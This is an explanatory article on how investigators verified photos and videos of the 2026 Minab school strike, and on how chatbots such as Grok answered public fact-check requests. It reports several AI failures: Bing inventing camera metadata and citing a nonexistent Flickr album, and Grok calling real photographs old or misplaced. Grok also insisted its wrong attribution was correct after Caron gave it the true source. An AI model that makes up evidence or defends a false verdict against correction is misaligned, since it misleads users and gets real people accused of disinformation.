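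The attack on the school in Minab shows the whole procedure, since several teams checked the same pictures and explained their methods. Verification was difficult because internet traffic in Iran fell by 98% that day, according to Human Rights Watch's *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026), and much of the footage came from Iranian state media or officials.

### Saving the file and finding the earliest copy

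Posts disappear and people re-edit what they share, so investigators save the post and the best available version of the file. The Berkeley Protocol, a United Nations manual, also instructs them to record the web address and compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. These steps let others confirm later that they are examining the same picture, though they don't show whether it is true.

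Edits can also matter to an investigation. One video that Iran's foreign ministry released pauses whenever a missile appears, and some of its frames are out of order. Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* describes these as minor glitches. Another of the ministry's videos showed only part of the attack, so Bellingcat asked the ministry whether a longer version existed but received no reply.

Investigators next look for the earliest copy. Nilo Tabrizy, the journalist who posted the school's coordinates, writes in New Lines Magazine that she took screenshots from several points in the video of the crowd and ran them through Google, Bing and Yandex. Using several frames helps because an earlier upload might contain only part of the video. The searches found nothing from before 28 February 2026.

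That made a recycled video unlikely. But someone could still have filmed the scene in another town that morning or generated it that afternoon, and a search for earlier copies would have found nothing in either case.

### Reaching the person who made it

Investigators can ask the person who filmed a scene for the original file, the rest of the recording and an explanation of where they were standing. This step largely failed in Minab. Human Rights Watch could not safely speak to witnesses or victims' families because of the internet shutdown and other restrictions, so it interviewed two people who had spoken to them. Amnesty International (2026) interviewed a teacher, a Minab resident and a human rights defender, all outside the country.

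Human Rights Watch could continue its investigation without witnesses, but it could not confirm the death toll of 168 that Iranian state media had reported by 4 March. It reviewed an official list of 57 of the dead and found 25 more names, some of them written on caskets and body bags in photographs.

Investigators can sometimes tell whether an image is real by finding who first posted it. Full Fact traced a different burial image, which circulated widely after the attack, to an account that said the image was AI-generated. Siwei Lyu, a media forensics specialist, analysed the image and reached the same conclusion.

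### Matching the school to a map

A source told Tabrizy that the school was next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base on Resalat Boulevard. She spent about half an hour following the road on Google Earth and OpenStreetMap, looking for a building and trees like those in the video. While confirming the spot, she saw that someone on Telegram had already matched the trees, building and kerb pattern to a satellite image.

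The coordinates she posted, which Chandra reproduces, round to 27.1099° N, 57.0848° E. Anyone can enter them into a free map program and compare the trees.

The choice of features matters more than their number. Grok's replies kept placing the video in Peshawar and listed the crowds, smoke, debris and a silver car as evidence. Most bombed schools have crowds, smoke and debris, and a car can be anywhere. Trees, kerbs and walls are more useful because they stay where they are and their arrangement differs from place to place.

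If five independent features each have a one in ten chance of appearing at a wrong site, only one wrong site in 100,000 will match all five. If each has a nine in ten chance, 59% of wrong sites will match. Real features are rarely independent, since many schools share a design, so an oddly shaped kerb is stronger evidence than another row of identical windows.

Two other researchers, Chris Osieck and Anno Nemo, arrived at the same coordinates. Tabrizy describes the three matches as independent, although she had seen the one on Telegram before she finished her own. Readers can check each match against the map. BBC Verify also confirmed clips of the aftermath and located a video of rescuers at the school.

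A match with a real place is also some evidence that a video isn't synthetic. NPR's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026) reports that AI-generated videos of the war typically lacked details of a specific place, unless the place was a famous landmark. To match, a fake video of an obscure street in Minab would have needed to show the street's trees in their actual positions.

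A matching location is becoming weaker evidence that a pictured event happened. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that some image generators now look up reference material online, so they can put a real street sign into an image of an event that never happened. People can also make a fake from a real photograph of the street. In both cases, geolocation confirms the background, but investigators need separate evidence to confirm the event.

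Ruling a place out takes much less work. Some pro-monarchy accounts shared a photograph that supposedly showed an Iranian missile misfiring onto the school. The photograph showed snow-capped mountains, which are not visible from Minab, and Ali Noorani, a user on X, identified the location as Zanjan, about 800 miles away. Thai PBS's *Images of alleged IRGC missile on Minab's school* also found that the images came from an unrelated event.

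### Establishing the time

Investigators could date the attack from the damage, but not from the trees and walls, which looked much the same the week before. A satellite picture shows the school intact at 10:23 on 28 February, and the first video of the attack appeared on social media at 11:47, according to Human Rights Watch. The missile therefore hit the school within those 84 minutes.

Shadows can narrow the time further once the place and date are known:

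1. The investigator finds an object and its shadow in the video, locates the object on a satellite picture, and works out the compass direction of the shadow.
2. The sun must have been in the opposite direction.
3. A program such as SunCalc shows where the sun was at each minute of that day. The investigator looks for the times that fit.

Bellingcat used shadows to estimate that a video filmed about 2.5 kilometres from the compound was taken between 10:30 and 11:30. It shows at least ten missiles hitting the area in 50 seconds. Another video, filmed nearer the compound, shows a missile hitting a clinic there and appeared to have been taken between 13:30 and 14:30.

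Shadows make these two periods easy to tell apart. In Minab in late February, they point roughly north-north-west at 11:00 and north-east at 14:00. Smaller time differences are harder to measure. Between 10:30 and 11:30 a shadow turns by only about 23 degrees, so misreading its direction by ten degrees changes the estimated time by nearly half an hour. Investigators could therefore use shadows to distinguish two waves of missiles, but not to determine whether the school was hit at about 10:45, as local media reported, or after 11:15, as Airwars reported.

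Analysis of the shadows also changed the account of the attack. *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls' school* (Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero, 2026) reports that on 9 March Carlos Gonzales, Bellingcat's head of research, said the school had probably been hit in the same attack as the clinic. Bellingcat's later analysis put the two strikes at least an hour apart. Bellingcat published the time ranges and the method, so readers can see why the account changed.

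### Comparing other views: the cemetery

The photograph of the graves, which Gemini had placed in Turkey and Grok in Jakarta, went through a similar process. *Mass burial of students in Iran*, by the Indian fact-checking site Alt News, started with a reverse image search. The search led to a post by Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, and to Reuters, which had published the picture on 2 March with a caption naming Minab.

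The search found a caption in which Reuters credited the picture to the Iranian Foreign Media Department and the West Asia News Agency. Because this traced the picture back to the Iranian authorities, it wasn't independent confirmation. Alt News therefore compared another view of the burial site, posted by Iran's embassy in India, with a picture on Google Maps, and concluded that the site was the cemetery in Minab.

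Human Rights Watch had satellite evidence that didn't depend on Iranian officials. An image from 1 March showed that workers had begun preparing the soil in one plot of the Minab Hermud cemetery, about 3.5 kilometres from the school. By 4 March, the plot had rows of new graves. The satellite images ruled out the foreign cemeteries. They also ruled out an old photograph of the Minab cemetery, which matching the photograph to a map could not have done.

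Iran's state news agency published a video of the graves being dug on 2 March. An aerial picture from that day showed at least 100 new grave positions, and workers were digging 83 of them with heavy machinery. Photographs from the funerals on 3 March showed crowds beside the graves. In one, 14 caskets were already in place and other graves were still empty.

Even with all this, Human Rights Watch couldn't verify that every grave was for someone killed at the school. An Indian politician had posted that the picture showed 165 graves for the girls. The location was right, but the picture wasn't enough to confirm the number.

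Later evidence also supported the location. PBS's *The Iranian school struck in the war's earliest attacks* includes Vahid Salemi's Associated Press photograph of the children's graveyard in Minab, taken months afterwards.

How strongly several views of a scene support each other depends on how independent their sources are. Wu and colleagues note that Google's Nano Banana Pro can work from up to 14 reference images and keep five characters consistent across pictures. Someone could use it to make a set of fake funeral photographs that agree with each other. The satellite pictures were stronger evidence than another photograph from the same ministry would have been, because a commercial company had taken them for its own purposes.

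### Who fired the missile

Confirming where and when the video was filmed didn't show who had attacked the school. Tabrizy left that question open on 2 March because she had no weapon fragments and no footage of the impact. Two days later DW confirmed the video was genuine, but said nobody could yet independently verify the accusations against the United States and Israel.

On 8 March, Bellingcat supplied the missing evidence by identifying the missile in the clinic video as an American Tomahawk. No other country in the war had Tomahawks. Its researchers had compared trees, walls, power poles and cables in the video with satellite pictures, checked the shadows, and looked for signs of AI generation. NPR traced the camera position to a housing development across the street, and Associated Press' *New footage raises likelihood the US struck an Iranian school* describes the agency's own match.

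But the video showed a missile hitting the clinic, not the school. In the longer-range video that Bellingcat examined later, the fourth impact was in the area of the school, but another damaged building stood only about 100 metres away, and Bellingcat couldn't tell which of the two the missile had hit. Iranian media had also shown fragments that Bellingcat identified as parts of a Tomahawk, but it couldn't verify where they had been found.

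The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed this kind of work on 10 March, saying, "Open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen." Six months later, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry described the attack as an American targeting error, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They said some Pentagon personnel had known within hours that the United States was responsible.

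The officials' account supports the investigators' findings. It also shows how much information the investigators lacked. They needed eight days to identify a weapon that people inside the Pentagon could have looked up, and public videos could not reveal why the school was a target.

### The same steps with an assistant

An assistant may mention all of these steps in its answer, but it usually leaves the user with less to check:

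| Step | What an investigator can provide | What an assistant usually provides |
|---|---|---|
| Save the material | The original post, the file and its hash | An answer about whatever copy the user supplied |
| Find the earliest copy | Dated links to the same picture | Links to pages, often found by searching with words |
| Reach the maker | An interview or the original file | Only what someone has already published |
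| Match the place | Coordinates and marked-up pictures | A place name and a list of visual clues |
| Establish the time | A range of times and the method behind it | Often a single date |
| Compare other views | Several pictures and their sources | A summary of the pages it found |
| Publish | A signed article that its publisher can correct | A reply to one user |

Another person can repeat Tabrizy's comparison with the same coordinates and satellite picture, but someone who asks a chatbot again may get a different answer, as Grok's users did with this video.

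Investigators and chatbots also differ when a verification step fails. Bellingcat said which building it couldn't identify, and Human Rights Watch explained why it had no witnesses, so readers could see the gaps. A chatbot that finds no match for a picture often names a place anyway. Chandra and the PolitiFact reporters also signed their articles, and their publishers can correct a mistake for every later reader. A chatbot's apology appears in one conversation and may have no effect on the next.

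Some of these differences come from how companies built the products. A developer could connect a model to an image index, satellite pictures and a sun calculator, and show the user a log of every step, which would make the answer much easier to check. But these additions would not give the model a trusted contact in Minab, or establish whether a message from abroad would put that contact in danger.

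### Where professional verification falls short

This work often takes much longer than the half hour Tabrizy needed. She had reported on Iran for years, knew which Telegram channels to read, and had a source who could name the road. Human Rights Watch published its findings a week after the attack, and Amnesty took more than two weeks. BBC Verify relied on a satellite picture from 4 March because it had little footage and no eyewitnesses. None of this could have helped someone who saw the video on the first afternoon and wanted an immediate answer.

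The work also needs material that may not exist. Human Rights Watch bought some of its satellite pictures, but even the best ones can't help locate a photograph of a child against a bare wall. Reverse image search can't help either if nobody has published the picture before. Investigators then have to reason from visible clues, and if there are too few, they should say they can't place the image.

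Newsrooms suggest shorter checks for ordinary users. DW recommends watching a video several times with the sound on and off, searching for a screenshot in Google Lens, and looking for footage from other angles. In one fake video of a missile hitting Tel Aviv, DW noticed that the antennas on a roof collapsed before the missile arrived. Thai PBS also suggests checking the history of the account that posted the material. These checks catch many recycled pictures and clumsy fakes in a few minutes, but they wouldn't have located the school in Minab.

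### Using an assistant for leads

Investigators have been testing chatbots as helpers since at least 2023, when Bellingcat's *Can AI Chatbots Be Used for Geolocation?* described trials of Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard. Asked to locate a street corner in Ottawa, Bing listed reverse image search, maps, metadata and visual clues, as a professional might. It then made up a camera model and exposure settings for a file that had no such data, and cited a Flickr album that didn't exist. Its coordinates were only a few hundred metres off, though it already had the city's name.

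Bard accepted corrections and eventually suggested the right neighbourhood. The tester, Dennis Kovtun, pointed out that he could tell this was partly correct only because he already knew the answer.

The models have become far better at identifying locations since then, and some experts now find them useful for leads, as Foeke Postma and Mike Caulfield told CJR. For Postma, a lead may be a sign, a plant or a style of building that he would not recognise immediately.

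Experts can get value from an unreliable tool because a wrong suggestion costs them only the time it takes to reject it. Let t be the time a search takes without help, c the time it takes to check a suggestion, and p the chance that the suggestion is right. If the expert checks the suggestion first and starts the full search only when it fails, then

Expected time = c + (1 − p) × t

Asking saves time when p, the chance that the suggestion is right, is greater than c / t, the time needed to check it divided by the time a full search takes. For example, if the full search takes three hours and checking takes ten minutes, a suggestion that is right half the time reduces the expected time to 100 minutes. Someone who accepts that suggestion without checking saves the full three hours but is wrong half the time. A suggestion that is right 6% of the time roughly breaks even if it is checked.

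The benefit of a suggestion depends on how quickly the expert can reject a bad one. If that takes an hour, the suggestion has to be right more than a third of the time to be worth having. Ruling out a plausible but wrong city could easily take that long, because an expert who can't find a street in the satellite images may just not have looked in the right part of town.

Even a guess that is right to within 25 kilometres, like many in Bellingcat's 2026 test, leaves about 1,960 square kilometres to search. That is a tiny fraction of Iran, but far more ground than the single road that Tabrizy's source gave her.

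It is much less clear how much time or accuracy experts gain in practice from using an assistant. The Georgia Tech study scored students and models separately, and Bellingcat's tests scored only models. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to give similar investigators the same new pictures, let only half the investigators use an assistant, and record both their errors and the time they take.

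This way of working protects people less if they lack such training. Tuquero, in *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*, passes on the advice to check the sources a chatbot gives instead of relying on its summary. That works when the source is a news agency's page showing the same photograph. It helps much less when the chatbot bases its answer on the shape of a roof, because the user may not know whether such roofs are common in many countries. Caulfield warned in CJR that people who lack such knowledge can't tell a chatbot's sound answers from the ones it makes up.

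## What wrong answers do in public

Most chatbots answer in private, but Grok replies on X under the post someone doubted. Anyone can read the answer, copy it or use it against the person who posted. Most of what researchers know about the public effects of chatbots' verdicts therefore comes from X.

### How many people ask, and about what

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted the English-language posts on X between February and September 2025 that asked Grok or Perplexity to check something. The February 2026 draft reports 1,671,841 requests, 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. A later version reports 1,555,275, according to *Fact-check? True!* (Wack and Warren, 2026).

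Either number leaves out more than half of the questions people ask Grok worldwide, if the languages they used that spring are typical. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, found that 48.9% of prompts to Grok were in English. On the other hand, some people tag Grok only to mock whoever posted. Wack and Warren used an AI model to sort requests from early 2026, and it classed about a quarter as rhetorical or as containing no question.

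Wack and Warren randomly sampled a tenth of the requests that matched their search terms in January and February 2026, which gave them a sample of 47,899. In about 90% of the answered requests, the dispute was over whether a stated claim was true. Only about 5% concerned whether an image or video was authentic.

That 5% is probably too low, mainly because of the search terms. The sample contains only replies that tagged Grok and included "is this true", "is this correct", "factcheck this" or "fact-check this". Someone who suspects a picture is more likely to write "is this real" or "is this AI", and Bobek and colleagues list "Is this real?" as a typical request for verification. As a made-up example, if the search missed 20 such requests for every 100 it caught, and all 20 were about pictures, the true share would be 25 out of 120, or 21%.

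The sorting may also have missed some questions about pictures, because the model read the post, the request and Grok's reply as text and saw no images. If a user wrote "is this true?" under a video captioned "Tel Aviv tonight", the model could easily have classed it as a question about a claim. The sample ends on 28 February, the day the war with Iran began, so it misses nearly all the questions about footage of that war.

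Even 5% comes to roughly 15,000 answered requests about pictures in two months, or more than 250 a day, when scaled up from the one-in-ten sample.

### The evidence in Grok's favour

For the later version of the study by Renault and colleagues, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. Wack and Warren report that Grok-3's verdicts agreed with a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%).

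The Grok bot did worse in the February draft. On 100 posts, it agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, significantly less than the 64.0% agreement among the fact-checkers. The newer sample of 188 posts is still small enough that chance could move Grok's figure by about seven points in either direction, so the newer result doesn't establish that Grok is as good as a professional. It does suggest that Grok is a reasonable guide to many of the claims people ask about.

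This is very weak evidence of how well Grok judges pictures. If about nine of the 188 posts (5%) involved disputes over images, Grok could have been wrong about all nine and still reached its overall score by agreeing with the fact-checkers on 61% of the rest. Checking a photograph also differs from checking a claim about a new law, because a text search can find the law and articles explaining it, while a photograph has to be found online or its location identified before any reporting about it is useful.

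Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most* says Grok's assessments may be more right than wrong at scale, but strongly advises against trusting Grok on a single piece of conflict imagery or fast-moving news. Indicator still tracks the posts that attract the most requests to Grok on a public dashboard, because many requests are a good sign of a viral falsehood or a newsworthy claim, whatever Grok answers.

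Grok's answers often give users little evidence to check. Wack and Warren found that 30.4% of answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence.

### Doubting things that are true

Of the 19,042 posts that Grok judged true or false, it judged 51.4% to be true, which suggests that people don't ask mostly about false posts.

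An obvious objection is that this treats Grok's verdicts as the truth. Wack and Warren therefore gave a sample of the posts to Perplexity. Excluding the posts it couldn't settle, Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This gives some reassurance about text but almost none about pictures, because Perplexity received only the post's words, date and author, and a note that an image or video was attached.

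If the figure is roughly right, people who ask are about as likely to be doubting something true as something false. In that case, a chatbot that rejects real photographs can do as much damage as one that accepts fakes. Yet most correction systems are designed to catch falsehoods. Wack and Warren calculate that 39 fact-checking organisations rated only 8% of about 116,000 claims true.

X's own system, Community Notes, cannot publicly confirm a post. Users who write a note must mark the post as either "potentially misleading" or "not misleading", and only notes with the "potentially misleading" label can appear under the post. X states this rule in its documentation, and Wack and Warren found the filter that enforces it in X's published code.

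People still wrote 2,981 confirming notes on the posts in the sample, and X displayed none of them. Raters called these notes helpful 60.6% of the time, compared with 50.0% for notes that flagged a post as misleading. X has said it plans to let confirming notes qualify for display eventually.

Under this rule, a note could warn readers about the AI-generated airport video in June 2025, but a real photograph that Grok has called old or fake can't receive a note saying that it is genuine. Users could write a note flagging Grok's reply as misleading, but notes on replies rarely appear. Of 5,384 replies that people had asked Grok about, only one had a displayed note.

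Grok's answers matter more because they come quickly. The typical reply in the 2026 sample took 59 seconds. Only 3.3% of the posts ever showed a Community Note, and those notes typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

Grok may even be reducing the supply of Community Notes, whose corrections it relies on. Indicator's *Grok is this true?* describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected how Community Notes would have developed if X had never introduced Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, users requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than projected. Renault and colleagues also saw a large drop in proposed notes, but don't claim that Grok caused it.

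### Small audiences, with exceptions

Most of Grok's answers reach few people. Bobek and colleagues collected 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025 and found that X had displayed the median reply 44 times, and that it had no likes, reposts or replies. A typical wrong answer therefore misleads the person who asked and perhaps a few others in the thread.

However, the median is a poor guide to the rare answer that spreads, and impressions on X don't include screenshots or copies on other sites. Atkinson found, for example, that Grok's wrong answer about the pictures of Yazan Abu Ful, the two-year-old in Gaza, had spread from a thread under Senator Bernie Sanders's post to Facebook and other platforms.

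A popular post can also attract hundreds of separate questions. Few people may see each answer, but a wrong claim repeated across those answers can reach many.

### People accused over real photographs

The French politician Aymeric Caron shared al-Qattaa's photograph of Mariam Dawwas on 3 August 2025. Orsini and Mahieddine report that people accused Caron of spreading disinformation after Grok attributed the photograph to the *New York Times* photographer Tyler Hicks.

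Caron argued with the chatbot in public. According to Brussels Signal's *French MP slams Musk's AI Grok for 'spreading fake news'* (2025), Grok told him it was designed to seek the truth and invited him to submit examples of fake news. When he gave it the photograph's real source, Grok still replied that its first answer was correct and that the later references concerned "a different photo". Caron complained that people on X were using Grok to judge their debates. He also asked his followers to share the picture because hundreds of people were questioning it.

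Internet users accused the newspaper *Libération* of manipulation over the earlier al-Qattaa photograph that Grok attributed to Yemen. RTVE and EFE in Spain later faced similar accusations over their pictures of the school in Minab.

The American news channel MSNBC went through much the same thing over a video of the October 2025 "No Kings" protests against President Trump. Grok said the footage dated from 2017 and that multiple fact-checks had confirmed this. There were no such fact-checks, according to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on "fact Checking AI"*. Grok had relied on a proposed Community Note that offered no evidence and had not passed X's rating process. Grok took two days to give the correct year.

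Grok wasn't solely to blame in that case. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that people spread screenshots of the proposed note before users had finished rating it, and then publicly accused MSNBC of manipulation. The false claim thus appeared to have a second source, even though X had never approved it for display.

These accusations are well documented, but how much of the doubt Grok caused is less clear. Israeli officials were denying that there was starvation in Gaza, and pro-Israel accounts were campaigning against the photographs. Some people who cited Grok had probably made up their minds already and would have found another reason to reject the pictures, but Grok gave them an answer that looked impartial.

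### Extra work for fact-checkers

When a chatbot misidentifies a real photograph, somebody has to prove that it is real. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch* (2025) says that many users repeated Grok's claim about the girl at the community kitchen in Gaza. DW, RTVE and Australia's AAP FactCheck each confirmed where the picture was taken. AAP and the Belgian broadcaster VRT also investigated the pictures of Yazan.

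Grok's mistake was easy to prove because the picture agencies had the details, but each newsroom still had to look them up, explain the mistake and publish an article. Fact-checkers, who normally spend that time on false claims, had to defend photographs whose original captions were right, because people had used Grok as a fact-checker and it had answered wrongly.

Fact-checking is still useful, because chatbots can read the published articles. Some of the wrong answers in Full Fact's trial became correct after Full Fact published its fact-checks. But an article published a day or two after a wrong answer may never reach the people who saw that answer.

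### Dismissing evidence of atrocities

War crimes investigators worry that if people can call any picture AI-generated, those responsible for an atrocity can dismiss real evidence of it. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend.

Opposition media and accounts in the Iranian diaspora dismissed authentic images of casualties in Minab as AI-generated or recycled, for reasons such as "the lighting is too good". Their claims spread widely before investigators confirmed the images. Mahsa Alimardani, who works on threats from technology at the human rights organisation WITNESS, describes this in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026).

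Alimardani describes people trusting their own eyes and doesn't mention chatbots. Grok's false answers about Kabul and Peshawar supported the same conclusion, so they may have contributed to the dismissals, but these would probably have happened anyway. Fake images of the victims and their graves were also circulating, so people had a sensible reason to be suspicious.

The fear is also more about public opinion than about the investigations themselves. Sam Dubberley, who leads Human Rights Watch's work on technology and investigations, told the Reuters Institute that fakes have not fundamentally changed how his team examines possible war crimes. Fakes do slow the work, because there is more material to sort through and more public doubt to answer. Restrictions on commercial satellite images, which are unrelated to chatbots, have also slowed investigators.

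Chatbots' wrong answers could later affect court cases. Human Rights Watch and Bellingcat preserve pictures for possible legal proceedings, and they now have to show that a picture isn't synthetic, as well as where and when it was taken. So far, it is only a fear that a court might reject genuine evidence because a chatbot called it fake.

### Do people believe the verdict?

Accusations show that some people repeated Grok's answers. But finding out whether an answer changes what people believe requires an experiment that randomly assigns who sees it.

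*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with political news headlines. The chatbot correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks written by humans did. The published version also reports that when the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, people believed that headline less.

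It may seem odd that a checker can catch nine fakes in ten and still be no help. But people's ability to tell the two apart also depends on what the checker tells them about true items. Suppose each verdict moves a person's belief by d points in the direction of the verdict, and the checker never declines to answer. The gap between the person's belief in real items and in fake ones then changes by

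Change in the gap = 4d × (B − 0.5)

where B is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of real items called real and the share of fakes called fake. If d is 10 points, a perfect checker widens the gap by 20 points. At the 63% that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored on the crisis videos, the gap widens by about 5 points. GPT-5.5, which called nearly every clip real, would widen it by less than one. These are calculations from an assumption about how people react, and nobody measured them. They also average over everything a person sees. For the one authentic video that the chatbot rejects, belief simply falls by 10 points.

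In a newer survey experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 American participants, fact-checks by language models made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. This helps when the verdict is right, but it also suggests that a wrong verdict could do real harm.

Republican and Democratic participants reacted differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, but not to those they knew came from Perplexity. The disputed pictures from Gaza and Minab were intensely political, so the same wrong answer may have persuaded some readers but not others.

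Neither result necessarily applies to photographs. People may trust a picture more than a headline and ignore a chatbot that calls it fake. Or they may defer to the chatbot more, because spotting a synthetic image seems like a technical job that a machine should be good at.

Researchers could test this fairly simply by showing people authentic crisis photographs, each with a chatbot's correct verdict, a wrong one, an admission that it can't tell, or no verdict, and asking how much they believe the picture. A day later, some participants should see a correction. Caron's critics could eventually have seen Grok admit its mistake, but nobody knows how many changed their minds.
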